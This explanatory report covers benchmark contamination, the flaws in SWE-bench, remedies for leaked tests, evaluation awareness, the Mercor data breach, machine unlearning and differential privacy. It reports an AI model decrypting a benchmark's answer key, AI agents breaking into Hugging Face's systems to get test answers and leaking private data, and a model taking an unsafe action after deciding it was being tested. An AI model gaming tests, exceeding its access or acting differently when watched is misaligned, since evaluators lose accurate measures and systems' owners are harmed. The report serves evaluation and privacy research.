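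A model can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing the questions in training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by what reaches the model:

- the question itself, in any wording
- the source behind the question, such as a published case report that a medical question draws on
- the outcome, if the question asks for a prediction and the training data includes later news
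- the pattern, if the model has practised on so many similar questions that it no longer needs the reasoning the test is meant to measure
- the answer, which a model with access to tools finds while taking the test

Keeping the questions private blocks only the first of these routes. Angulo and colleagues had coders examine 41 documents that report or describe evaluations, and none addressed all five.

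A benchmark can be contaminated for one model and not for another. If a developer finished collecting a model's training data in 2023, the model cannot have learned questions written in 2024, so the benchmark still measures it fairly even if every later model has memorised the answers. But the benchmark can no longer fairly compare that model with its successors. Even training data collected before a benchmark was published may contaminate it, because many test writers build their questions from material that was already public.

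### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, has this problem. Its 500 problems come from real bugs in open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the unrepaired code, writes its own repair, and succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. Programmers had already published the original repairs, so a model could learn them from the projects.

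OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as two separate reasons.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests by having at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required a detail the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working repairs. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

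The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were hard for models. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so little room was left to measure progress.

Test writers can correct faulty tests of this kind, which lower scores, by rewriting them and running the models again. Rewriting the tests does not undo contamination, which raises scores, because the model keeps what it has learned. The two faults also interact, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the unmentioned function name and passes where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a detail from the project's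 later release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact problem text for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's ID alone. These examples prove that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but not how much of each model's score depends on that exposure.

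OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after finding only rare and milder contamination in it, but later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. An automated review judged 200 of them broken, and a team of engineers judged 249 broken. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests accepted incomplete repairs, a flaw the engineers found in 9.4% of the problems. Faulty tests can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so a suspiciously high score does not prove a leak.

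### Catching a model reciting the test

A model gives better evidence of a leak when it writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four *base models*, which have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. People usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. Qin and colleagues let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote the next questions in the benchmark, in order and with the correct answers, and one copied a spelling mistake from the original.

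The team counted a question as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together and in the original words. Only capitalization and spacing could differ. The team ignored anything already in the prompt.

They applied this rule to 20 benchmarks. The clearest case was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Baidu's model reproduced 96.3% of them, along with 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team then recalculated every score, counting each leaked question as wrong.

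| Base model | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Baidu's model falls from first place to last. Reassuringly, two developers got good scores with little sign of leakage.

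The adjusted score for a benchmark with *n* questions is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ(1 − *ℓ*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model answered question *i* correctly and *ℓ*ᵢ is 1 if it could recite that question. Baidu's model answered all 164 HumanEval problems correctly and could recite 158 of them. Only six count towards the adjusted score, so it falls from 100 to 6/164, or 3.66%.

Because the model got every question right, its adjusted score of 3.66% is the share of questions that it could not recite. This may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them, and the adjustment gives no credit for that. Dropping the 158 leaked problems and marking the model on the other six would put its score back at 100%, because it got all six right. But six problems are too few to measure its ability well, since a model that can solve only 61% of such problems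 would still get all six right about one time in 20.

The adjustment can also be too small, because the strict rule misses leaks. HumanEval+ uses essentially the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and its own reference solutions. Baidu's model reproduced only 6.1% of it, presumably because it had learned the older solutions. Its adjusted HumanEval+ score therefore barely falls, although the model was plainly trained on most of the problems. A result of zero does not prove that the training data was clean, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Matches can also occur without contamination. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model exposed to one can often produce the other, and all four models "reproduced" 13% to 14% of it.

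Qin and colleagues also found signs of leakage in a finished model. On 9 of 63 computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. This happened on one task with its predecessor. The team concludes that the problem is accelerating, but four base models and one pair of successive versions are weak evidence for a trend.

### Correcting the score

A developer can estimate a contaminated model's true score more fairly if it plans for this before training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose planting a few test questions in the training data on purpose and keeping others out. The developer then knows for certain which of these questions the model has seen, and can use them to calibrate a detector that estimates, for every other question, the probability *p*ᵢ that the model memorised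 it. A second model estimates *c*ᵢ, the probability that the tested model would have answered correctly without having seen the question. The corrected score is the average of

*p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ.

For a question that is probably clean, this relies on the model's actual answer. For one that it probably memorised, it substitutes the estimate.

Suppose a model has memorised 30 of 100 questions and answers all of them correctly, along with 35 of the other 70. Its raw score is 65%. Counting the memorised questions as wrong gives 35%, and dropping them gives 50%. But perhaps the leaked questions were harder than the rest, and the model would have solved only six of them without memorisation. Its true score is then 41%, which the formula gives if both estimates are accurate.

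Calibrating a simple detector took as few as ten planted questions. However, when Wei and colleagues tested detectors on models with 8 billion weights, the detectors barely distinguished questions that had appeared once in training from questions that had never appeared. They were nearly perfect for questions repeated 64 times or more. The method also requires the developer's cooperation during training, so outsiders cannot use it to interpret a finished model's score.

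### How much exposure raises a score

Experimenters can measure the effect of a leak directly by causing one. The results vary widely with the model, the number of copies and the kind of question.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a model with 7 billion weights. A version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Another version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. The leaked questions produced more than half as much improvement as the 1.2 million clean examples, with about 1% of the data.

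In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) isolated the effect more carefully, using 2,048 programming tasks that each had four plausible values to choose from. Singh picked the correct value arbitrarily, so models could not work it out by reasoning. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, to compare accuracy on the same task with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The added training ran at less than half strength, so other settings could give larger or smaller effects.

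In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the pretraining data of small models (at most 344 million weights). Up to about ten copies barely changed the models' scores, but with about 100 copies the models solved nearly every problem. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so fewer copies may be enough to raise the scores of commercial models, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

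The last two experiments gave different results on whether rewording the questions removes the advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost all of it, because they had memorised long solutions word for word. Singh's models kept most of it after a paraphrase, and some of it after a change to the structure of the task. They were much larger and had learned one short fact per task, which they could apply whatever the wording. A hidden requirement in a programming test is more like a short fact than a long mathematical solution, so rewording the bug reports in SWE-bench would probably not make the test fair again.

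Later training weakens the effect of contamination but does not reliably remove it. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained contaminated models for longer on fresh text, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning heavily contaminated models on separate practice problems did the same, apparently because they forgot the memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems. But the three models that OpenAI questioned about SWE-bench had been through their developers' full training and could still reproduce repairs from memory. A model may also relearn the test questions if new crawls of the web pick them up again.

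### What each remedy loses

Since a leaked test rarely recovers, most remedies either replace it or try to delay the next leak.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Recall of the old ones | Direct comparison with earlier scores |
| Private questions | Copying by web crawlers | Outside checks on the questions |
| Encrypted or password-protected files | Accidental copying | Some convenience, and all protection if anyone posts a readable copy |
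| Canary strings | Training on marked files by developers who filter them out | Very little, but careless or dishonest developers can ignore them |
| Altered questions | Word-for-word recall | Certainty that the new version is equally hard |
| Data that is hard to learn from | Training on the released file | Readable questions and easy use with any model |

Replacing the questions is the only remedy that works well after a leak, and it can come close to rotation. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, generates its 1,200 test questions from a secret 32-byte key. If the questions leak, its makers can use a new key to generate another set from the same templates, which should be about as hard as the old one. This works because a computer can produce endless versions of a calculation by changing the numbers, which is harder to do with software bugs or legal cases.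 A new key does not help if models learn the templates, which is the fourth route on Angulo and colleagues' list.

Al-Lawati and colleagues note that constantly renewing a benchmark takes a lot of work and makes progress harder to track, because the scores come from different tests. Test writers can make the scores comparable by running older models on the new questions. They have to do this before the models' hosts withdraw them, which could happen at any time.

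A test stays useful for longer if its questions are private. Burkert and colleagues publish scores on their 30-language test but show the public only examples that are not in it. Outsiders therefore have to trust the people who run the test. *MedPhysBench* reduces this problem by publishing a hash of its secret questions, so that its makers cannot change them later without detection. But outsiders still cannot use the hash to check whether the questions are good. OpenAI's engineers could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read it, and a private benchmark with equally bad tests might go uncorrected for years. The questions also become less private each time a hosted model takes the test, because its developer receives them.

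Encryption keeps a crawler from picking up readable answers, but a capable model may be able to decrypt them. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's model recognised that it was taking a web research test called BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Anthropic found 11 questions in one version of the test that the model had solved in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model got eight of them right the second time, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score nearly four times as much, which illustrates how much that kind of adjustment can understate ability.

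In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face, but Angulo and colleagues note that an independent investigation concluded the attack targeted the scoring system.

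A *canary string* is a long random code that test writers put in every file of a benchmark, so that developers can search their training data for it and leave those files out. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022. Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to omit one. But it protects only the files that contain it, and only if developers choose to filter them out. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will usually leave the string behind. Some well-known models have recited BIG-bench's string, so at least some documents containing it ended up in their training data. Developers can catch more copies by also searching for the text of the questions, although this misses translations and loose paraphrases.

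Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones and can show how much a model depends on the familiar version. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the modified versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder for any model. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fix the changes in advance, choose ones that preserve what the test measures, and report both scores.

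Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, publishing tests that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it stores the results of its calculations and uses them to write the answer. The researchers would publish these stored results instead of the question. A developer could not train on them in the usual way, because training needs the original words. Other models store their results differently, so evaluators would need a mathematical translation from one model to another, and any translation errors would affect the scores. Another weakness is that a model that can answer the question from the stored results can probably repeat it too, and someone could then publish the text.

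Test writers can combine these remedies. They might publish a practice set with a canary string, so that others can inspect the style and quality of the questions, and keep a second set private for the scores that matter. When they replace the private set, they could release it so that outsiders can check it for faults. This would come too late for people whom a fault had already misled, but it would give test writers a reason to be careful.

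### When the test measures safety

A leaked safety test is a more serious problem if it measures behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime, than if it measures dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software. A model that has learned the expected answers to a behaviour test looks safer than it is, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Memorising the answers to a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add unnecessary safeguards.

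A model might also learn from published tests what tests look like in general. It could then behave well whenever it recognises one, even if the questions are new. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

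Heidari and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested inside six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier research, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and measured the average difference in each model's internal activity. They then checked whether the same difference separated real conversations from questions in a published honesty test. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

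For two of these models, the team could also examine earlier stages of training. The difference was already present after pretraining, became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Models plausibly learn to recognise tests partly from pretraining data, which includes published tests and many discussions of them, but the measurements do not establish this. A question written for an honesty test reads differently from a casual chat message, and a model might distinguish the two without having seen any benchmark. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the published tests and then give both a new test.

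It is also uncertain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) covers models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both aroused suspicion and been easier to refuse. In one run, the model decided that it was in a simulated test, guessed that it was expected to follow the instruction, and took the unsafe action.

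There may also be no single sign that a model knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models and finds at least three kinds of awareness that are only weakly related. Only one of the 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant. A developer that trains a model to stop mentioning tests may therefore lose the most convenient warning sign without removing the model's ability to recognise tests.

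Fresh questions may only partly repair a safety test. They remove the advantage of memorised answers, but a model may still recognise a new test if it resembles the old ones. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, for example by building them from real conversations, though this raises privacy problems and gives them less control over what they measure. They can also put canary strings in the tests themselves and in papers and transcripts that describe safety tests. Keeping everything secret would protect the tests better, but outsiders could not then check a developer's claim that its model is safe.

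## Can exposed training data be taken back?

Memorisation inflates a model's score when the training data includes test questions, and it can also expose private data if the model repeats, say, a medical record to a stranger. Private training data can also leak without a model, when a thief copies the files from the company that collected them. The company can delete its own copy but not the thief's. Memorised data poses a different problem, because even a developer who holds every copy of the model may not know how to remove one record from the weights.

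### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a US start-up that pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026 intruders reached it through LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by attacking a widely used security scanner. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that collected passwords, API keys and database credentials from any computer that installed them. LiteLLM dates the release to 24 March, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The Next Web says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor described itself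 as one of thousands of companies affected.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the gang published samples, including what appeared to be internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The data allegedly also includes source code, a user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions. These allege that the breach exposed facial biometric data, interview recordings and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

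Mercor's contractors cannot change their faces the way the company could change its stolen credentials. Replaceable biometric templates would not have helped if the thieves took the recordings themselves. Although a face is hardly secret, a long video of someone talking, together with their identity documents, is far more useful to an impersonator than a photograph from the web.

The AI companies also worried that Mercor's files may have revealed how they select data, instruct the people who label it and plan their training. The harm to the companies should fade with time, unlike the harm to the contractors. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and later ended it, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going.

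Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that it had completed its investigation. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* quotes its finding that "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. One lawsuit alleges that more than 40,000 people were exposed. Both claims could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor also said that it had found no evidence of fraud and that the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers work on their own platforms.

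The gang's claims about how much data it took are unconfirmed and vary from hundreds of gigabytes, in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, to as much as four terabytes, in Nolan's account. Mercor reported its findings to each customer separately, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any company's training methods got out. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor offered its experts free credit monitoring, which may limit the harm but does not retrieve the data.

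The lawsuits also allege that Mercor trained AI systems on interview recordings without properly telling people, which Mercor denies. If it did, a contractor's recording could be in a model as well as in the thieves' files.

### What a model memorises

A model can know something without having memorised any particular record. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a definition that separates the two. Let *x*ᵢ be the first part of record *i* and *y*ᵢ the part the model has to supply. The record's memorisation score is

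Pr[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ] − Pr[*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where *f* is a model trained on all the data and *g* is a model trained on everything except record *i*. The probabilities cover the random choices that make each training run slightly different.

Suppose that 90% of models trained with a patient's record complete her diagnosis correctly, and 10% of models trained without it do so by guessing. The score is the difference, 0.8. A sentence giving the capital of France scores about zero, because a model would learn that from thousands of other pages. Unusual records score highest, since nothing else in the data would let a model work them out. The records of people with rare diseases therefore score high, and these people are also the easiest to identify.

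Models don't always output memorised text in normal use, but attackers can try to extract it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of which was training data, and the team collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. A host can block this attack, but the passages stay in the model's weights.

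### Removing a record or a whole subject

People who ask a developer to make a model forget something may want either of two things, and most researchers call both *unlearning*. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word *untraining* for removing the effect of particular examples. The ideal result is a model trained on the same data without those examples. They would keep *unlearning* for removing everything the examples stand for, such as a concept or a behaviour. The ideal result is then a model that never saw any example of that concept or behaviour, including examples nobody listed for removal.

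Suppose a woman's address appears on five web pages and she asks a developer to remove one of them from its model. Perfect untraining would meet the technical definition of success, but the model could still give her address from the other four pages, so she would probably not consider her request met. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge can list some examples but wants the whole subject gone, which is why keeping the subject out of pretraining looks more promising.

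The two aims also need different tests. A model retrained without a record may still answer some questions about it correctly by generalising from similar records. A model that gets every such question wrong has therefore changed too much to match one that was never trained on the record, and its unusual errors may reveal whose record the developer removed.

### Retraining without the data

The reliable but expensive way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without that record. If the developer finds every copy of the record in the data, the removal is exact because the new model was never trained on it.

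In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method that is also exact but takes less computation. The developer divides the data into separate portions, or *shards*, trains one small model on each and combines their answers, for example by a vote. With 20 equal shards, removing a record means retraining one model, about 5% of the system. In the team's tests, sharding the data and saving copies of the models during training made removal 4.63 times faster on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers.

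The saving shrinks when requests come in batches. If *k* records are spread at random over 20 shards, the share of the system that needs retraining is on average

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 40% for ten records and 95% for sixty. The developer can reduce this by keeping each person's records in one shard. Otherwise a single customer with a long history might force it to retrain everything.

Sharding also makes the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. If a fact appears in only one shard, only one model learns it, and the other 19 may outvote that model. For a large language model, the loss of accuracy would be severe, and the host would have to run 20 models for every answer. It makes more sense to train one model on text that nobody is likely to want removed, and to use shards only when fine-tuning on private records.

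### Adjusting the finished model

*Approximate unlearning* avoids retraining by altering the finished model. The simplest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training changes the weights *θ* to reduce the model's error on a text, and this method changes them to increase it, usually while protecting everything else. The developer looks for weights that make

−*E*_forget(*θ*) + *λE*_keep(*θ*)

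small, where the two terms are the model's errors on the text to remove and the text to keep, and *λ* sets how much the second matters. Afterwards the model does badly on the removed text, which could mean that the knowledge has gone or only that the model no longer expresses it.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, briefly fine-tuned models after unlearning to try to tell whether information had been deleted or only suppressed. In one test, a model with six billion weights went through 100 removal requests in a row. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the removed text and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the text it was meant to keep, which left it practically useless. The team then fine-tuned it on the removed text, and the two figures rose to 80.0% and 65.0%.

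Fine-tuning on the removed text teaches it to the model again, so a high score on that text is weak evidence that the model had retained it. But the model also recovered its knowledge of the text it was meant to keep, which the fine-tuning did not include, so that knowledge must have survived. Xu and colleagues also found that as little as 10% of the removed text was enough to restore performance. This should worry anyone whose record is partly public, though some of the improvement may be general skill with that kind of text rather than memory of the other 90%.

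Stronger unlearning may have removed the knowledge, but it also permanently ruined the model. With a learning rate six times higher, the model scored zero on both kinds of text, and fine-tuning raised neither score above about 2%.

Xu and colleagues found one promising exception, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised that accuracy only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on text the model was meant to keep also fell, by 14 points. The researchers also did not test the method by fine-tuning on any of the removed text, which restored knowledge fastest in their other experiments. They sensibly call the result "seemingly" irreversible.

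### Checking that the data has gone

A person who asks for removal usually sees only the model's answers, which are a poor guide to whether the information is gone. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a test of the model's internal activity. The test gives the same sentence to the original model and the unlearned one, then copies the unlearned model's activity at one layer into the original. If the original can still produce the removed fact from that activity, the unlearned model contains the fact in some form. The score runs from 0, where the knowledge is intact, to 1, where it is gone as completely as if the developer had retrained the model without it.

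To compare this score with 19 others, they trained 30 models on a set of facts and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. Theirs scored 0.971, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A common measure that compares the wording of a model's answers with the removed text scored 0.722. However, calculating their score requires a model trained without the data, which approximate unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. The score is therefore useful for choosing between unlearning methods on small models, but of little use for checking a single request to a leading developer.

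*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) examines what evidence a developer could give a person who asked for facts to be removed from a model. The researchers tested eleven removal methods on invented biographies, which no model could have learned elsewhere. A good method had to remove the requested facts, preserve the others, hide from outsiders which facts it had removed, and leave a measurable difference the developer could use as proof. No method did all four. Only one preserved the other facts well enough, and it failed to hide what it had removed.

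The last two requirements conflict, because a sign that proves the removal to one person may reveal it to everybody. Tiwary and colleagues address this by keeping the original model to draft each answer. The system rejects drafts to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. This improved the scores, but it only filters the answers, because the original model still contains the data and still writes them. The developer also computes the proof, so the person has to trust the developer's result.

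A model may regain access to training data even after the data has been completely removed from its weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) points out that many AI products now consult document stores, caches and memories of earlier conversations. A developer who removes a record from the weights therefore also has to delete any copies in those sources.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

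Exact removal has a weakness of its own if someone kept the earlier model. The old and new versions differ because of the removed data, so the difference is a clue to what it was. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this into an attack. For each possible next word, the attacker takes its probability under the old model, *p*_old, and under the new one, *p*_new, and computes

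log *p*_new + *w*(log *p*_old − log *p*_new).

With *w* greater than 1, the score favours words that became less likely after the removal. To keep the text sensible, the attacker ignores words to which the old model gave a very low probability, then picks the remaining word with the highest score.

Suppose the next word in a patient's note is a diagnosis. The old model gives diabetes a probability of 40% and asthma 30%, and the new model gives them 45% and 5%. An attacker using only the old model would choose diabetes. With *w* = 2, the score is the logarithm of *p*_old²/*p*_new, and that ratio is about 0.36 for diabetes and 1.8 for asthma. The attacker therefore chooses asthma, because its probability fell sharply after the removal.

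Wu and colleagues tried this on artificial medical records, with an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker recovered none of the records in full from the new model alone, 14% from the old one, and 21% by using both. Most of the danger came from the old copy, and the removal made it worse. On news articles, comparing the old and new versions raised the share of passages recovered exactly from 10% to 22% for one model, but only from 38% to 44% for another that had memorised more to begin with.

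Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep the old version. With a hosted model, an attacker would need to have saved the old model's word probabilities before the removal, and the host can make that harder by not showing them. *TRACE* (2026) reports an attack that rebuilds much of the text removed by approximate unlearning. The attacker needs the weights of both versions but doesn't need to know any of the text beforehand.

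Developers have good reasons to keep old versions, such as being able to go back if an update fails. Sharded training also works faster with saved copies, and the proof of removal that Tiwary and colleagues propose depends on the original model. Mixing the removal with other changes to the model hardly weakens the attack. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, it was only slightly less successful.

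### Differential privacy

A developer can avoid much of this by limiting, from the start, how much any record can affect the model. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes that limit exact. Let *A* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two sets of data that differ by one record. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *R* of possible models,

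Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *R*] + *δ*.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a tiny allowance *δ*. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At *ε* = 0 and *δ* = 0, no record has any effect, so the model learns nothing.

To train this way, a developer limits how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues trained a small model this way to recognize handwritten digits. The table shows the accuracy they achieved and the protection provided at each *ε*. The third column is calculated for an attacker who starts with even odds that a person's record was in the data, and it ignores *δ*.

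| *ε* | Largest change in probability | Most certain the attacker can become | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |
| No privacy | No limit | 100% | 98.3% |

At *ε* = 8 the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the worst case. At *ε* = 2 it is already useful against memorisation. A model that has never seen someone's nine-digit Social Security number has about one chance in a billion of guessing it. If the number appears in one record, and *δ* is one in ten billion, training on that record raises the chance to at most 7.5 in a billion.

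The guarantee is weaker for repeated data. Ten copies of a record count as ten records, so *ε* = 2 becomes 20 and the permitted change grows to a factor of 485 million. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates first, or set the limit per person rather than per record.

Differential privacy reduces a model's performance more on language than on reading digits, which is an easier task. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that it trained from scratch with *ε* = 2. Google found it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A hospital might accept that for an internal tool, but a company selling a general assistant would lose customers.

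Differential privacy has to be in place before training because it describes how the developer made the model. Once ordinary training is over, a training record has already had its full effect on the model, and nobody knows how much noise would be enough to hide it. Any copy made before the noise is added has none. Wu and colleagues added noise late, while retraining without the removed data. With enough noise, their attack did about as well as it would with the old model alone, so the old model still leaked what it had before. At that noise level, the new model was barely more useful than if they had never fine-tuned it.

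Xu, Du and colleagues note that differential privacy limits the influence of training data but does not carry out a later request to remove some of it. A developer could reasonably argue that a record with almost no influence hardly needs removing, though a regulator might disagree.

### What erasure rights can do

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended. California law gives a similar right. Under the GDPR, an organisation that has passed the data on must also tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

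A contractor can use these rights against Mercor but hardly against Lapsus$, so a request to delete an interview would have been far more useful before March 2026.

Applying the right to a trained model is harder, partly because lawyers disagree about whether a model contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a developer can treat its model as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. The board added that regulators may order a developer to erase unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models that it had built with customers' pictures.

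Deleting a whole model is more thorough than any unlearning, but a regulator will rarely want to destroy a product with millions of users over one person's record. Enforcement is also uncertain. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but according to Xu, Du and colleagues, a court later overturned the decision.

A developer may offer to filter a model's answers instead of removing the data. In a 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb said OpenAI had told a public figure it could block answers about him but could not correct the wrong birthday ChatGPT gave. The GDPR sets no technical test for whether someone's data has been removed from a model, so he could not have cited a standard that the filter failed to meet.

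A deletion request still has some effect even if the developer doesn't change the current model. Developers replace their models often. If they erase a record from the stored data, the next model they train from scratch will not learn it, unless a new web crawl brings it back. For a hosted model, this achieves exact removal once the host has retired the old version and deleted its saved copies.

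## How much should be spent on preventing a breach that cannot be repaired?

An organisation can spend money on preventing breaches or on cleaning up after them. Prevention is worth much more when nobody can repair the breach, because the harm goes on for as long as the stolen secret is useful. An organisation that can repair a breach quickly and cheaply can tolerate one now and then.

### The cost of a permanent loss

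Let *H* be the harm a breach does in a year, measured in dollars. If the owner takes *T* years to restore the safeguard and spends *R* on the repair, the breach costs

*HT* + *R*.

If a breach causes $10 million of harm a year, and repairing it takes 0.1 year (about five weeks) and costs $1 million, the total cost is $2 million.

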